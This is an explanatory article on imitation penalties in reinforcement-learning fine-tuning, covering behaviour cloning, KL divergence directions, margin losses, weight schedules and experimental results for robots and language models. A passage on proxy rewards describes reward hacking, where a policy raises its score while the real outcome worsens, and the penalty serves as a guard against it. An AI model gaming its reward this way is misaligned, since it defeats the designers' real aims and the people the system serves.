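# Imitation penalties in reinforcement learning fine-tuning and the problem of compounding error

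## Policies, demonstrations and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and rewarding the actions that turn out well. Engineers often use it to fine-tune a system that already has some skill. Many add an imitation penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the system's choices depart from those of an expert, usually a person, who has demonstrated the task. Robots, simulated cars and language models are all trained this way. The approach inherits compounding error, a known problem in imitation learning. A small mistake can lead the learner into situations that the expert's demonstrations don't cover, where further mistakes are more likely. One proposed solution is to have the expert correct the learner's own behaviour instead of only demonstrating the task.

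### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a human driver can keep a car on a narrow road. The state is everything that matters for the next decision: the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and the shape of the road ahead. An action is something the car can do in that state. For simplicity, the car can only steer left, hold straight or steer right. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

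After every action, the car arrives in a new state and receives a number called the reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the example of +100 for reaching a goal and −10 for hitting an obstacle. For the car, +1 for reaching the end of the road and −1 for leaving it would be enough. One complete drive is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, T. A one-minute drive with ten decisions a second has T = 600. Reinforcement learning aims to find a policy with the highest expected total reward over the episode, often with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

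A real controller receives a camera image, not the state. The same definitions apply with the image in place of the state, though the controller may perform worse because of information the image leaves out.

### Behaviour cloning

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions an expert took in them. If the driver covers the road twenty times, the recordings contain 12,000 state-action pairs. Behaviour cloning applies ordinary supervised learning to these pairs, with the state as the input and the driver's action as the correct answer. The program shuffles the pairs, draws a small batch, measures the current policy's error in predicting the driver's actions, adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats.

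The usual measure of error, or loss, is −ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the driver's action a in state s. A policy that gives the driver's action a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 on that state-action pair. At 0.5 the loss is 0.693, and at 0.1 it is 2.303, so the loss is large when the policy strongly favors other actions. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the squared distance between the policy's angle and the driver's often replaces the logarithm. Both losses treat the pairs as unrelated, although in a real drive each state depends on the one before.

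Much of cloning's appeal is that it needs no reward function or trial and error. The expert also does not have to be the best possible. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) set the goal as a policy that earns nearly as much reward as the expert, whoever the expert is, without the learner observing that reward. Santana notes that the expert can be a scripted controller or another trained policy instead of a human.

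A language model is a policy too. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines the state as the prompt together with the text so far, and the action as the next token. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model already trained to predict general text and trains it further on a curated set of prompts and responses. Its loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated token. This makes it behaviour cloning with tokens as actions, which is also how *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it. Unlike in driving, where a gust of wind can move the car, the next state is always the old text with the new token added at the end.

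### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from the rewards its own driving earns rather than from a list of correct answers. Training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than the policy usually gets from the same state, and lowers the probability of actions that led to less. This difference in reward is called the action's advantage. Much of the work on imitation penalties uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which follows this scheme but limits how much a single update can change the policy.

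*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* points out that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of a reinforcement-learning update, in which the actions come from a fixed dataset and each has an advantage of 1. Cloning therefore gives every recorded action equal credit, including the driver's mistakes, and discourages an action only by favoring another. Reinforcement learning scores the learner's own attempts, so the learner can discover that the driver brakes too early, but only by trying to brake later.

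Learning by trial and error from scratch is slow, so practitioners often start from a policy that already works somewhat and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. *AeroManip-VLA* (2026), a study of flying robots that handle objects, allows PPO to begin either from scratch or from a policy made by behaviour cloning. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) started from OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. The model first went through a round of training on a small set of demonstrations produced by a motion-planning program. They then froze it and used reinforcement learning to train a small set of added parameters.

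During reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a policy can forget what it learned from demonstrations before it has learned anything from reward to replace it. Poyarkov and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting.

### Which states the learner sees

A policy's state distribution is how often each state occurs when that policy acts. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) defines it as the average, over all T steps, of the distribution of states at each step t when the policy has chosen every earlier action. The distribution depends on the policy because the policy's actions affect which states come next. A steering mistake puts a car in a less familiar position, while an image classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph it receives.

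In a simple example with invented numbers, a car is always either at the centre of the road or at its edge, and it drifts from the centre to the edge on 1 step in 100, whoever drives. The human driver always steers straight back, and so spends about 1 step in 100 at the edge. Now suppose a learner matches the driver perfectly at the centre but, at the edge, steers back only one time in ten. In the long run, the learner spends 1 step in 11 at the edge, about nine times as often as the driver, even though it agrees with the driver in the state where the driver spends 99% of the time.

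Behaviour cloning measures error on the driver's state distribution, because those are the states in the recordings, but performance depends on the learner's state distribution. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a policy with low imitation error on the driver's states may still have a large error on the states it reaches itself. The same gap exists in text generation. During supervised fine-tuning, the preceding text always comes from the demonstration, as *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) stresses, while a model in use continues text it has written itself.

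### KL divergence

To pull one policy toward another, training needs a number for how far apart they are. The common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same actions it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) ),

where the sum runs over all actions a. It is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, spell out the conventions for zeros: an action that p never takes adds nothing, and if p takes an action to which q gives no probability at all, the divergence is infinite.

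Say the road bends gently to the left. The driver steers left with probability 0.9 and holds straight with probability 0.1. The learner gives each of these actions 0.5. Then

KL(driver‖learner) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

KL(learner‖driver) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

The results differ because the first line averages over what the driver does and the second over what the learner does. They disagree most about holding straight, which the learner does five times as often as the driver, and this disagreement has a weight of 0.1 in the first line and 0.5 in the second. If the driver becomes more certain, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the first figure rises to 0.637 and the second to 1.614. If the driver never holds straight, the first rises only to 0.693, while the second is infinite.

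Behaviour cloning minimises the divergence in the first direction, KL(driver‖learner), in the driver's states. Its loss, the average of −ln π(a | s) over the driver's actions, differs from this divergence only by the randomness in the driver's choices, which training cannot change. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) derives the same equivalence for language models.

The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the learner cannot copy the expert exactly. According to Liu and colleagues, KL(expert‖learner) encourages the learner to cover everything the expert does. KL(learner‖expert) lets the learner concentrate on the part it can copy, and discourages actions that the expert would rarely take. Suppose a branch has fallen in the middle of the road, and the expert driver passes it on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A learner whose steering angle follows a single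 bell curve cannot do both. KL(expert‖learner) favours a wide curve centred between the two, which points the car at the branch, while KL(learner‖expert) favours picking one side.

### Why pull a learner toward human actions

Imitating humans is useful to a learner mainly when the reward is infrequent or incomplete. The reward may come too rarely to learn from, score behaviours equally when people would not regard them as equal, or favour the wrong behaviour.

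When reward is rare, a policy that imitates demonstrations can reach it far more often than one that acts at random. Suppose the road has twenty bends, and only one of three steering actions keeps the car on the road at each bend. A policy that steers at random reaches the end about once in 3.5 billion drives, and it gets no reward to learn from until it does. A policy that agrees with the driver nine times in ten reaches the end about once in eight drives. Robot experiments show the effect on a smaller scale. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), a robot that earned reward only for a finished stack of three blocks took about twice as long to learn when the researchers removed the cloning term from its objective. On longer tasks, it never succeeded without the term. With four blocks and a reward for partial progress, the robot without the term added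 a single block and then paused, since another attempt risked knocking down the stack. Poyarkov and colleagues likewise found that guidance from demonstrations brought their robot model close to the success rate of ordinary reinforcement learning in about half the training steps.

Different policies can earn the same reward wherever people rely on conventions. Traffic is as safe when all cars keep left as when all keep right, so a reward for safe arrival cannot determine which side a policy should learn. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained driving policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars. They warn that a policy trained only to arrive safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Adding a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of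 human driving cut the at-fault collision rate from 2.1% to 0.7% in simulated traffic that replayed recorded human drivers. The recorded drivers could not react to the policy's car, and the policy was trained from scratch, so the result is evidence about the penalty but not about fine-tuning. It does suggest that very little human data can be enough to teach a policy which convention to follow.

A reward that omits something people care about is harder to deal with, because the learner then gains by departing from human behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) lists what the reward for a self-driving car would have to weigh, including arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and other things that are difficult to measure. Designers settle for a proxy, which is a measure that tracks the real aim under ordinary behaviour. Among typical human drivers, for instance,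 a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. Optimising the proxy hard can break that link, so that the score rises while the outcome gets worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. On the narrow road, a reward for a quick arrival would favour taking every bend as fast as the tyres allow. The human driver slows down, so a penalty for departing from the driver's actions protects the passengers' comfort even though the reward doesn't include it.

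Laidlaw and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem. If the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations that some base policy meets, then a learner that maximises the proxy minus a suitable penalty for leaving those situations has a guaranteed minimum improvement in true reward. The stronger the correlation, the weaker the penalty can be. Their penalty compares the states and actions that the learner and the base policy reach, whereas the penalty commonly used with language models compares only the probabilities of actions. This difference could matter because, as in the two-state road example, a learner can agree with the driver almost everywhere the driver goes and still spend its time somewhere else.

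## How disagreement with a human's actions is penalised

Nearly all imitation penalties fit one formula:

J(π) = E[ Σ r(s, a) ] − α · E_d[ D(s) ]

The objective J(π) is the expected total reward when the policy π acts, minus a penalty for departing from the expert's choices. The penalty is α E_d[D(s)], where D(s) measures how far the learner's choice in state s departs from the expert's, E_d averages D(s) over a distribution of states d, and α sets how much that average counts. Training searches for the policy with the highest J, and the designer has to choose D, d and α.

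The weight α sets how much a unit of disagreement counts against reward. At α = 0.5, one unit of disagreement offsets half a unit of reward. The value of α means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward changes the best policy exactly as halving α would. The penalty also depends on whether the designer sums the disagreement over an episode or averages it. A drive on the narrow road has 600 steps and earns +1 at the end. A disagreement of 0.01 per step adds up to 6, so at α = 0.1 the penalty is 0.6, more than half of what the drive can earn. With averaging, the penalty would be 0.001. Papers also write the weight as β, λ or τ.

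### A margin on action values

Some reinforcement-learning methods have no action probabilities to compare with a human's. They estimate an action value Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on, and they choose the action with the highest estimate. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, put the penalty on the values themselves. For a recorded state in which the human took action a_E, their loss is

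J_E = max_a [ Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a) ] − Q(s, a_E),

where the margin l is 0 for the human's action and 0.8 for every other action. *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (2020) spells out when this loss reaches its minimum: the human's action must have the highest value and lead every other action by at least the margin.

Suppose the driver steers left, and the learner's estimates are 2.0 for left, 1.5 for straight and 0.5 for right. Adding the margin of 0.8 to the two actions the driver didn't take raises straight to 2.3 and right to 1.3, so the loss is 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3. The learner already ranks left highest, but by less than the margin, so training widens the gap. If the driver had held straight instead, the margin would raise left to 2.8, and the loss would be 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3.

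Hester and colleagues needed this margin loss because demonstrations contain no evidence about actions the human never took. Q-learning moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus the highest estimate in the next state. When the data are all demonstrations, that highest estimate may be an arbitrary value for an action nobody has tried, and the error spreads to earlier states. The margin loss keeps the estimates for untried actions below the estimate for the human's action. Hester and colleagues gave it a weight of 1.0 alongside the losses that train the value estimates, and applied it only to human data, which ranged from 5,574 to 75,472 steps per Atari game.

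The margin can also preserve the human's mistakes. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* warns that the margin can make improving on the demonstrator impossible. Suppose the human's action in some state is worth 1.0, another action is worth 1.5, and both appear equally often in training. Minimising the squared errors of the two estimates plus the margin loss, with a weight of 1 on that loss, gives estimates of 1.5 for the human's action and 1.0 for the better one, so the learner picks the worse action. In this set-up, the learner picks the better action only if its advantage exceeds the penalty weight. However, the loss applies only in recorded states, and Hester and colleagues' learner did beat its best demonstration in 14 of 42 games.

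The margin loss needs a short list of actions to compare, but a robot's joints move continuously. Seo, Uruç and James (2024), in *Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning*, worked around this by dividing each joint's range of movement into five intervals, choosing the interval with the highest value, and dividing that into five again. Three rounds distinguish 125 positions per joint while comparing only five values at a time. They applied the margin loss to each joint separately in every round.

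### Errors on recorded actions

A learner that outputs an action, or action probabilities, can use behaviour cloning's own loss as the penalty. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, a robot arm learned from batches of 1,024 steps of its own experience and 128 steps of human demonstration. The penalty was the squared distance from the human's action, and it applied only to the demonstration steps. The gradient of the reward term had a weight of 0.001 and the average squared distance a weight of 1, which makes α equal to 1,000 in the notation used here. α is so large partly because the two terms are in different units. The arm lost one point for every step on which the object was away from its target, so its discounted return could fall to −50, while its actions lay in a small fixed range.

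Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, penalised half the squared distance between the learner's action and the expert's. This penalty had its own weight and was used alongside the losses that train the policy and the action values. Each batch contained a fixed mixture of 25% expert recordings and 75% learner experience.

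In one of their two robot-training variants, Poyarkov and colleagues added the other loss used in cloning, the negative log-likelihood −ln π(a | s), to PPO, with a motion planner as the expert. If a policy's action is normally distributed with mean μ and a fixed standard deviation σ, then −ln π(a | s) equals (a − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Squared distance is therefore a negative log-likelihood under the assumption that the expert's actions vary by the same amount in every state.

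The negative log-likelihood keeps falling as the recorded action becomes more probable, whereas the margin loss stops falling once that action's lead is large enough. Raising the action's probability from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, cuts the negative log-likelihood from 0.105 to 0.010. If a human acts differently in the same state on different occasions, the negative log-likelihood is lowest when the learner reproduces the frequencies of those actions. The margin loss pushes the learner towards whichever action was recorded each time, so its updates conflict. Hester and colleagues compared their method, which uses the margin loss, with an earlier and essentially identical method that uses the log-likelihood. The margin version scored higher on both games they tried, but two games are too few to settle which loss is better in general.

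### Divergence from a reference policy

Demonstrations record actions only in states the human visited. To have something to compare the learner with in any state, a designer can train a reference policy on the demonstrations, freeze it, and penalise the KL divergence between its action probabilities and the learner's.

The literature calls KL(learner‖reference) the reverse KL and KL(reference‖learner) the forward KL. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse KL as penalising actions that the reference policy rarely takes, and the forward KL as penalising neglect of actions that it often takes. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the reverse KL worked better for training a small language model on mathematics.

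The gradients show how strongly each direction pulls. A neural network usually gives each action a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. According to *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026), the gradients with respect to the score of action a are

forward KL: π(a) − π_ref(a)

reverse KL: π(a) · [ ln( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) − KL(π‖π_ref) ]

If a learner choosing between two actions gives a 0.1% probability to one that the reference policy takes 10% of the time, the forward KL pulls that action's score up with a strength of 0.099. The reverse KL pulls it up with a strength of only 0.005, because its pull is multiplied by the learner's small probability. If the learner instead takes an action 50% of the time and the reference policy takes it 0.1% of the time, the forward KL pulls the score down with a strength of 0.50 and the reverse KL with 1.73.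 Lowering the reference probability to one in a million leaves the forward pull at 0.50 but doubles the reverse pull to 3.45. The reverse pull has no upper limit, whereas the forward pull can never exceed 1. Designers therefore have reason to prefer the forward KL if they worry about forgetting, and the reverse KL if they worry about strange new behaviour.

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) describes reverse KL as more popular than forward KL in published algorithms, but Poyarkov and colleagues chose forward KL for their second variant. The published formula doesn't always match what the program does. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so many programs estimate the divergence from the sampled token alone. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, examined the estimator in GRPO,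 the main algorithm for training language models to reason. The estimator is w − 1 − ln w, where w = π_ref/π for the sampled token. Its average value is the reverse KL, but its gradient is, on average, that of the forward KL, so the training log shows the reverse KL while the program reduces the forward KL.

A forward KL penalty amounts to behaviour cloning with the reference policy as the expert, as Zhang and Ba also note. In each state, the policy being trained copies the reference policy's full set of action probabilities instead of one recorded action. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that this extra information may be why their reference policy guided the robot more reliably than the recordings did.

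For robots with bell-curve policies, the reverse KL has a simple form. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, build their analysis on it. When the learner and the reference policy have the same spread, it reduces to

(μ − μ_ref)² / (2σ_ref²),

a squared distance divided by the reference policy's own variance. Let the learner steer 2 degrees away from the reference policy. If the reference policy's standard deviation is 2 degrees, the penalty is 0.5, and if it is 0.2 degrees, the penalty is 50. The reference policy's confidence thus sets the strength of the penalty in each state. This is useful where the confidence comes from consistent human behaviour and harmful where it comes from nothing.

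### Which states enter the penalty

On the two-state road, the average penalty depends heavily on which states it is averaged over. The learner differs from the driver only at the edge, where its negative log-likelihood is −ln 0.1 = 2.303. The average penalty is 0.023 over the driver's states, of which about 1 in 100 is at the edge, and 0.209 over the learner's own states, of which 1 in 11 is at the edge.

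One option is to compute the penalty in the expert's states, using the recorded actions. These are the human's own and require no further labelling. Hester and colleagues, Goecks and colleagues, and *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* all do this. The drawback, illustrated by the figure of 0.023, is that behaviour common for the learner but rare for the driver barely affects the penalty.

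Another option is to compare the learner with a reference policy in the states the learner visits. This weights each disagreement by how often it actually occurs, and it still takes none of the human's time during training. However, the reference policy is learned from the same recordings. Twenty drives contain about 120 steps at the edge of the road, and in calm weather they might have contained none. The reference policy would then still produce probabilities there, but they would be guesses.

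The remaining option is to show the expert the states the learner visits and ask what to do in each. The labels are then the expert's real answers, and each state counts in proportion to how often the learner visits it. DAgger, a pure imitation method, collects labels this way, and a penalty can use them just as it uses recordings. The expert must be available throughout training, which *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* gives as the reason DAgger is difficult to use in practice.

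Seo and colleagues broadened the recorded data with little extra effort by adding each of their robot's successful attempts to the demonstrations. The penalty then also applies in states the human never reached, but there it penalises departures from the robot's own earlier actions. That is reasonable if success is all that matters, but less so if the aim is human-like behaviour.

With a penalty on the learner's states, a designer must also decide whether an action should bear the cost of disagreements that come later. Rudner and colleagues subtract the divergence from the reward at every step, so the quantity to maximise is

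Σ γ^k [ r(s_k, a_k) − α · KL( π(·|s_k) ‖ π_ref(·|s_k) ) ],

where γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count less. A careless action at the centre of the road now costs more if it leads to the edge, where the learner and the reference policy disagree. Training can lower the total either by changing what the learner does at the edge or by keeping it away from there. Poyarkov and colleagues instead compute the divergence in the states of each batch and reduce it directly. That changes the learner's actions in those states but gives it no reason to avoid them.

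Zhang and Ba compared the same two designs for language models. They call the first sequence-level, because each token is penalised for all later divergence in the text, and the second token-level. Only the sequence-level version follows the true gradient of the stated objective, but they recommend the token-level one for reasoning tasks, where the texts are long and the reward is reliable. They report that the sequence-level penalty did not help there. They aimed for higher scores and did not measure the sequence-level penalty's advantage in keeping a learner in states where the reference policy is a good guide.

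### The best policy under a KL penalty

For the reverse KL, a short derivation gives the exact policy that training aims for. Consider a single state and a single action, after which the episode ends. The learner maximises

F(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − α Σ π(a) ln( π(a)/π_ref(a) ).

Define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1:

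π\*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp( r(a)/α ) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(a) · exp( r(a)/α ).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(a) = α ln( π\*(a)/π_ref(a) ) + α ln Z. Substituting this into F cancels the reference policy and leaves

F(π) = α ln Z − α · KL(π‖π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity and calls π\* an exponential tilt of the reference policy.

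Suppose the reference policy takes the first action with probability 0.9 and the second with 0.1, and that the rewards are 0 and 1. At α = 1, the second action's share before rescaling is 0.1 · e = 0.272, against 0.9 for the first, so its probability rises to 0.272/1.172 = 0.23. The penalty keeps the learner taking the human's usual action most of the time, even though the second action always earns more. The two actions are equally likely when α equals the difference in reward divided by the logarithm of the reference policy's odds, which here is 1/ln 9 = 0.455. At α = 0.25, the second action has a probability of 0.86. With a more confident reference policy, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the actions become equally likely only at α = 1/ln 99 = 0.218.

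Zhang and Ba derive the corresponding optimum for the forward KL. It is π_ref(a) · α/(c − r(a)), where c is the constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the same example, the probability of the better action under each penalty is:

| α | KL(learner‖reference) | KL(reference‖learner) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.455 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
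| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 |

When the penalty is strong, the learner moves further toward the reward under the forward KL than under the reverse KL, but as the penalty weakens, the forward KL keeps more probability on the reference policy's most likely action. At α = 0.1, that action has a probability of 0.09 under the forward KL and almost zero under the reverse.

The two penalties differ most for an action that the reference policy never takes. The reverse KL is infinite if the learner gives that action any probability, so the learner never takes it, however large the reward. The forward KL penalises such an action only for the probability it takes from actions the reference policy does take. If the reference policy always takes the first action and the rewards are again 0 and 1, the best learner under the forward KL takes the second action with probability 1 − α, or 0.75 at α = 0.25.

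The single-step formula also covers the usual way of training language models, which treats a whole response as one action and gives it one reward. At α = 0.1, earning one point more than another response multiplies a response's odds against it by e^10, or about 22,000. In tasks with many steps, the action value Q replaces the reward. Rudner and colleagues' policy moves toward the reference policy multiplied by exp(Q/α), where Q is calculated after subtracting the penalties of later steps.

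### Setting the weight

The simplest option is to keep α fixed, as Hester and colleagues did at 1.0. However, the learner then always compromises between maximising reward and imitating the human. In the example above, a learner with α = 0.25 under the reverse KL gives the worse action a probability of 0.14 no matter how long it trains.

Poyarkov and colleagues removed the compromise by letting the weight run down. With t counting training steps, their schedule was

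α(t) = α₀ for t < 100,000

α(t) = α₀ · ( 1 − (t − 100,000)/200,000 ) for 100,000 ≤ t < 300,000

α(t) = 0 from then on.

The penalty's weight starts at 0.6, falls to 0.3 at step 200,000 and reaches zero by step 300,000 of a one-million-step run. In tests, a constant weight of 0.6 did no better and required running the reference model until the end. Demonstration Augmented Policy Gradient, an earlier method for robot hands, also shifts the balance between imitation and reward, using a weight function that Goecks and colleagues describe as heuristic.

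A designer can also set a limit on the average KL divergence and have the training program maximise reward within that limit. After each batch, the program measures the divergence, raises α if it is over the limit and lowers α if it is under. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, limits of 0.07, 0.51 and 1.58 on the reverse KL lead to values of α of about 1, 0.455 and 0.25. The designer no longer needs to know the scale of the rewards. But a limit on the average allows large departures in a few states, since a divergence of 1 in one state out of a hundred adds only 0.01 to the average.

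The Q-filter in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* adjusts the penalty state by state. It keeps the squared distance for a recorded step only if

Q(s, a_E) > Q(s, π(s)),

that is, if the critic, the network that estimates action values, rates the human's action above the learner's. If the driver brakes too early for a bend and the critic has learned that braking later is worth more, the penalty disappears in that state and remains in the others. The filter suits imperfect demonstrations, and in one of the tasks, which involved sliding a puck to a target, only 7 of the 100 human demonstrations succeeded. It is only as good as the critic. Early in training the critic's estimates are poor, and if it overrates the learner's action, it switches off the penalty in a state where the learner needed it.

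The choice of method depends on why the penalty is there. If demonstrations serve only to lead the learner to a rare reward, they are no longer needed once it earns that reward regularly, and a decaying weight or a Q-filter makes sense. If the penalty stands in for something the reward leaves out, such as the passengers' comfort or the side of the road to drive on, both methods remove it when it is most needed. The critic learns from the reward, so it will rate a fast, uncomfortable bend above the human's slow one, and the Q-filter will then stop penalising the learner for departing from the human's action. A fixed weight or a budget keeps the protection but also preserves some of the human's mistakes.

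### Techniques that resemble an imitation penalty

PPO's limit on each update measures the policy's movement from a different starting point. Let ρ be the learner's current probability for an action divided by the probability it had when the latest batch of experience was collected, and let A be the action's advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage gains nothing more once its probability has grown by 20%. The next batch then starts from the new probability. Twenty-two such rounds are enough to take an action from a probability of 0.01 to more than 0.5. The limit slows the policy down without tying it to any expert.

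Oh and colleagues note that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps the clipping but omits the penalty for moving away from a reference policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses two KL terms, one to keep the learner close to the policy that produced the latest batch and one to keep it close to a fixed reference policy. Zhang and Ba's reference policy is a running average of the learner's past parameters, so it changes more slowly than the learner. This steadies training, but after enough updates the average has also moved away from the human's behaviour, and staying close to it no longer means imitating the human.

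An entropy bonus rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, usually to encourage exploration. Rudner and colleagues and *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* both point out that it is a KL penalty whose reference policy chooses uniformly at random. With n actions, KL(π‖uniform) equals ln n minus the entropy of π. The bonus contains no information about the expert and can work against imitation. The driver who steers left with probability 0.9 and holds straight with probability 0.1 has a divergence of 0.77 from random steering, so a learner that copied the driver exactly would be penalised.

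A supervised warm start uses behaviour cloning only to initialise the policy, so nothing keeps the policy near the expert afterwards. Warm starts and penalties are often used together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Hester and colleagues made 750,000 updates on demonstrations before their learner took its first action, and Goecks and colleagues also trained on demonstrations first. Poyarkov and colleagues tested the warm start alone, and after a million steps it performed worse than either of their penalties.

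Inverse reinforcement learning also begins with demonstrations, but it infers the reward function that the expert seems to be maximising and then trains a policy on it. If a driver slows down at every bend, for example, the inferred reward might be for comfort. An imitation penalty compares actions directly and needs a reward to begin with. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* therefore left inverse reinforcement learning out of its comparisons, since its robot had a known reward. An inferred reward can score states that no demonstration covers, but it may be wrong there because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The driver may instead care about tyre wear or the speed limit, and each of these motives would lead to a different speed on a straight road.

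## What imitation penalties have achieved in training

Researchers may also use the demonstrations behind an imitation penalty to warm-start training or to give the critic extra examples, and either could explain an improvement. The clearest evidence of the penalty's own effect comes from experiments that removed only the penalty and kept the demonstrations.

### Faster learning when reward is rare

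*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks into a tower at a target position. The researchers demonstrated the task in virtual reality, discarded more than half of their attempts because they had knocked the tower down, and trained with 100 demonstrations. The full method computed the imitation penalty on these demonstrations and also mixed them into the experience from which the robot learned. When the researchers removed the penalty but kept the demonstrations in that experience, the robot learned more slowly with three blocks and failed with more, so a lack of access to the demonstrations cannot explain the worse results.

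Starting from a cloned policy could not replace the penalty either. Behaviour cloning on its own stacked two blocks in 65% of attempts and three blocks in 1%. Reinforcement learning that started from the cloned policy finished with the same rates, while the full method reached 99% on both tasks. The critic was untrained at the start, and its arbitrary estimates ruined the cloned policy in the first round of updates. Training the critic beforehand on stored data did not help. The evidence is firmest for three blocks, where the researchers ran each method five times; they could manage only two runs for four or five blocks and one for six.

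Poyarkov and colleagues made a similar comparison with their robot model. They cloned a policy from 2,000 of their motion planner's demonstrations and used it as the warm start and the reference policy. Plain PPO used none of these demonstrations. They measured success in familiar scenes and in 15 altered ones, with changes to the images, the instructions or the movements required.

| Method | Training steps | Success, familiar scenes | Success, altered scenes |
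|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | none | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Plain PPO | 1 million | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| PPO started from the cloned policy | 1 million | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| PPO with a penalty on recorded actions | 1 million | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| PPO with a penalty toward the reference policy | 1 million | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Plain PPO | 2 million | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The warm start and the two penalties used the same demonstrations, so extra data cannot explain why the penalties did better than the warm start, though it may explain part of their lead over plain PPO. In the altered scenes, the warm start gained 0.05 over plain PPO, and the penalties gained a further 0.05 and 0.08. The warm start was weak in scenes that called for different movements, where it succeeded 51% of the time, against 67% for plain PPO and 79% for the penalty toward the reference policy. It did best of all with altered images. Poyarkov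 and colleagues suggest that reward changes a policy's movements less easily once the policy has closely fitted the demonstrations. None of their runs combined the warm start with a penalty.

Plain PPO caught up after two million steps. The penalty therefore saved simulator time but required collecting 2,000 demonstrations, and it did not produce a better policy than longer training without it.

Most configurations had two training runs and some had only one, which is too few to rank the two penalties. The tests of the penalty's weight are another reason for caution. Success in the altered scenes was 0.77, 0.63 and 0.52 with starting weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.64 with plain PPO, which has a weight of zero. Poyarkov and colleagues read the first three results as a sign that stronger guidance helps, but in that case plain PPO should have scored lowest. Either a weak penalty is worse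 than none, which would be surprising, or chance differences between runs are as large as some of the differences in the table.

A penalty can also preserve a skill long enough for reinforcement learning to improve it. Poyarkov and colleagues describe an ablation (a run with one component removed) from Video PreTraining, a 2022 project by Baker and colleagues in which a policy first learned to act from unlabelled online videos. Without the KL penalty, reinforcement learning improved the policy at first, but then training collapsed. Baker and colleagues attributed the collapse to catastrophic forgetting. The runs with and without the penalty both started from a pretrained policy, so here too a good starting point was not enough to ensure success. Poyarkov and colleagues' own warm-started policy improved slowly but did not collapse, perhaps because the original model stayed frozen.

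### Behaviour that people can anticipate

Programs that learn by playing against themselves often become strong in ways that people find hard to follow or cooperate with. To address this, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applies a penalty when the program chooses a move, not during training. The program uses a policy cloned from human games to guide its search, then balances the expected result against the KL divergence from that policy.

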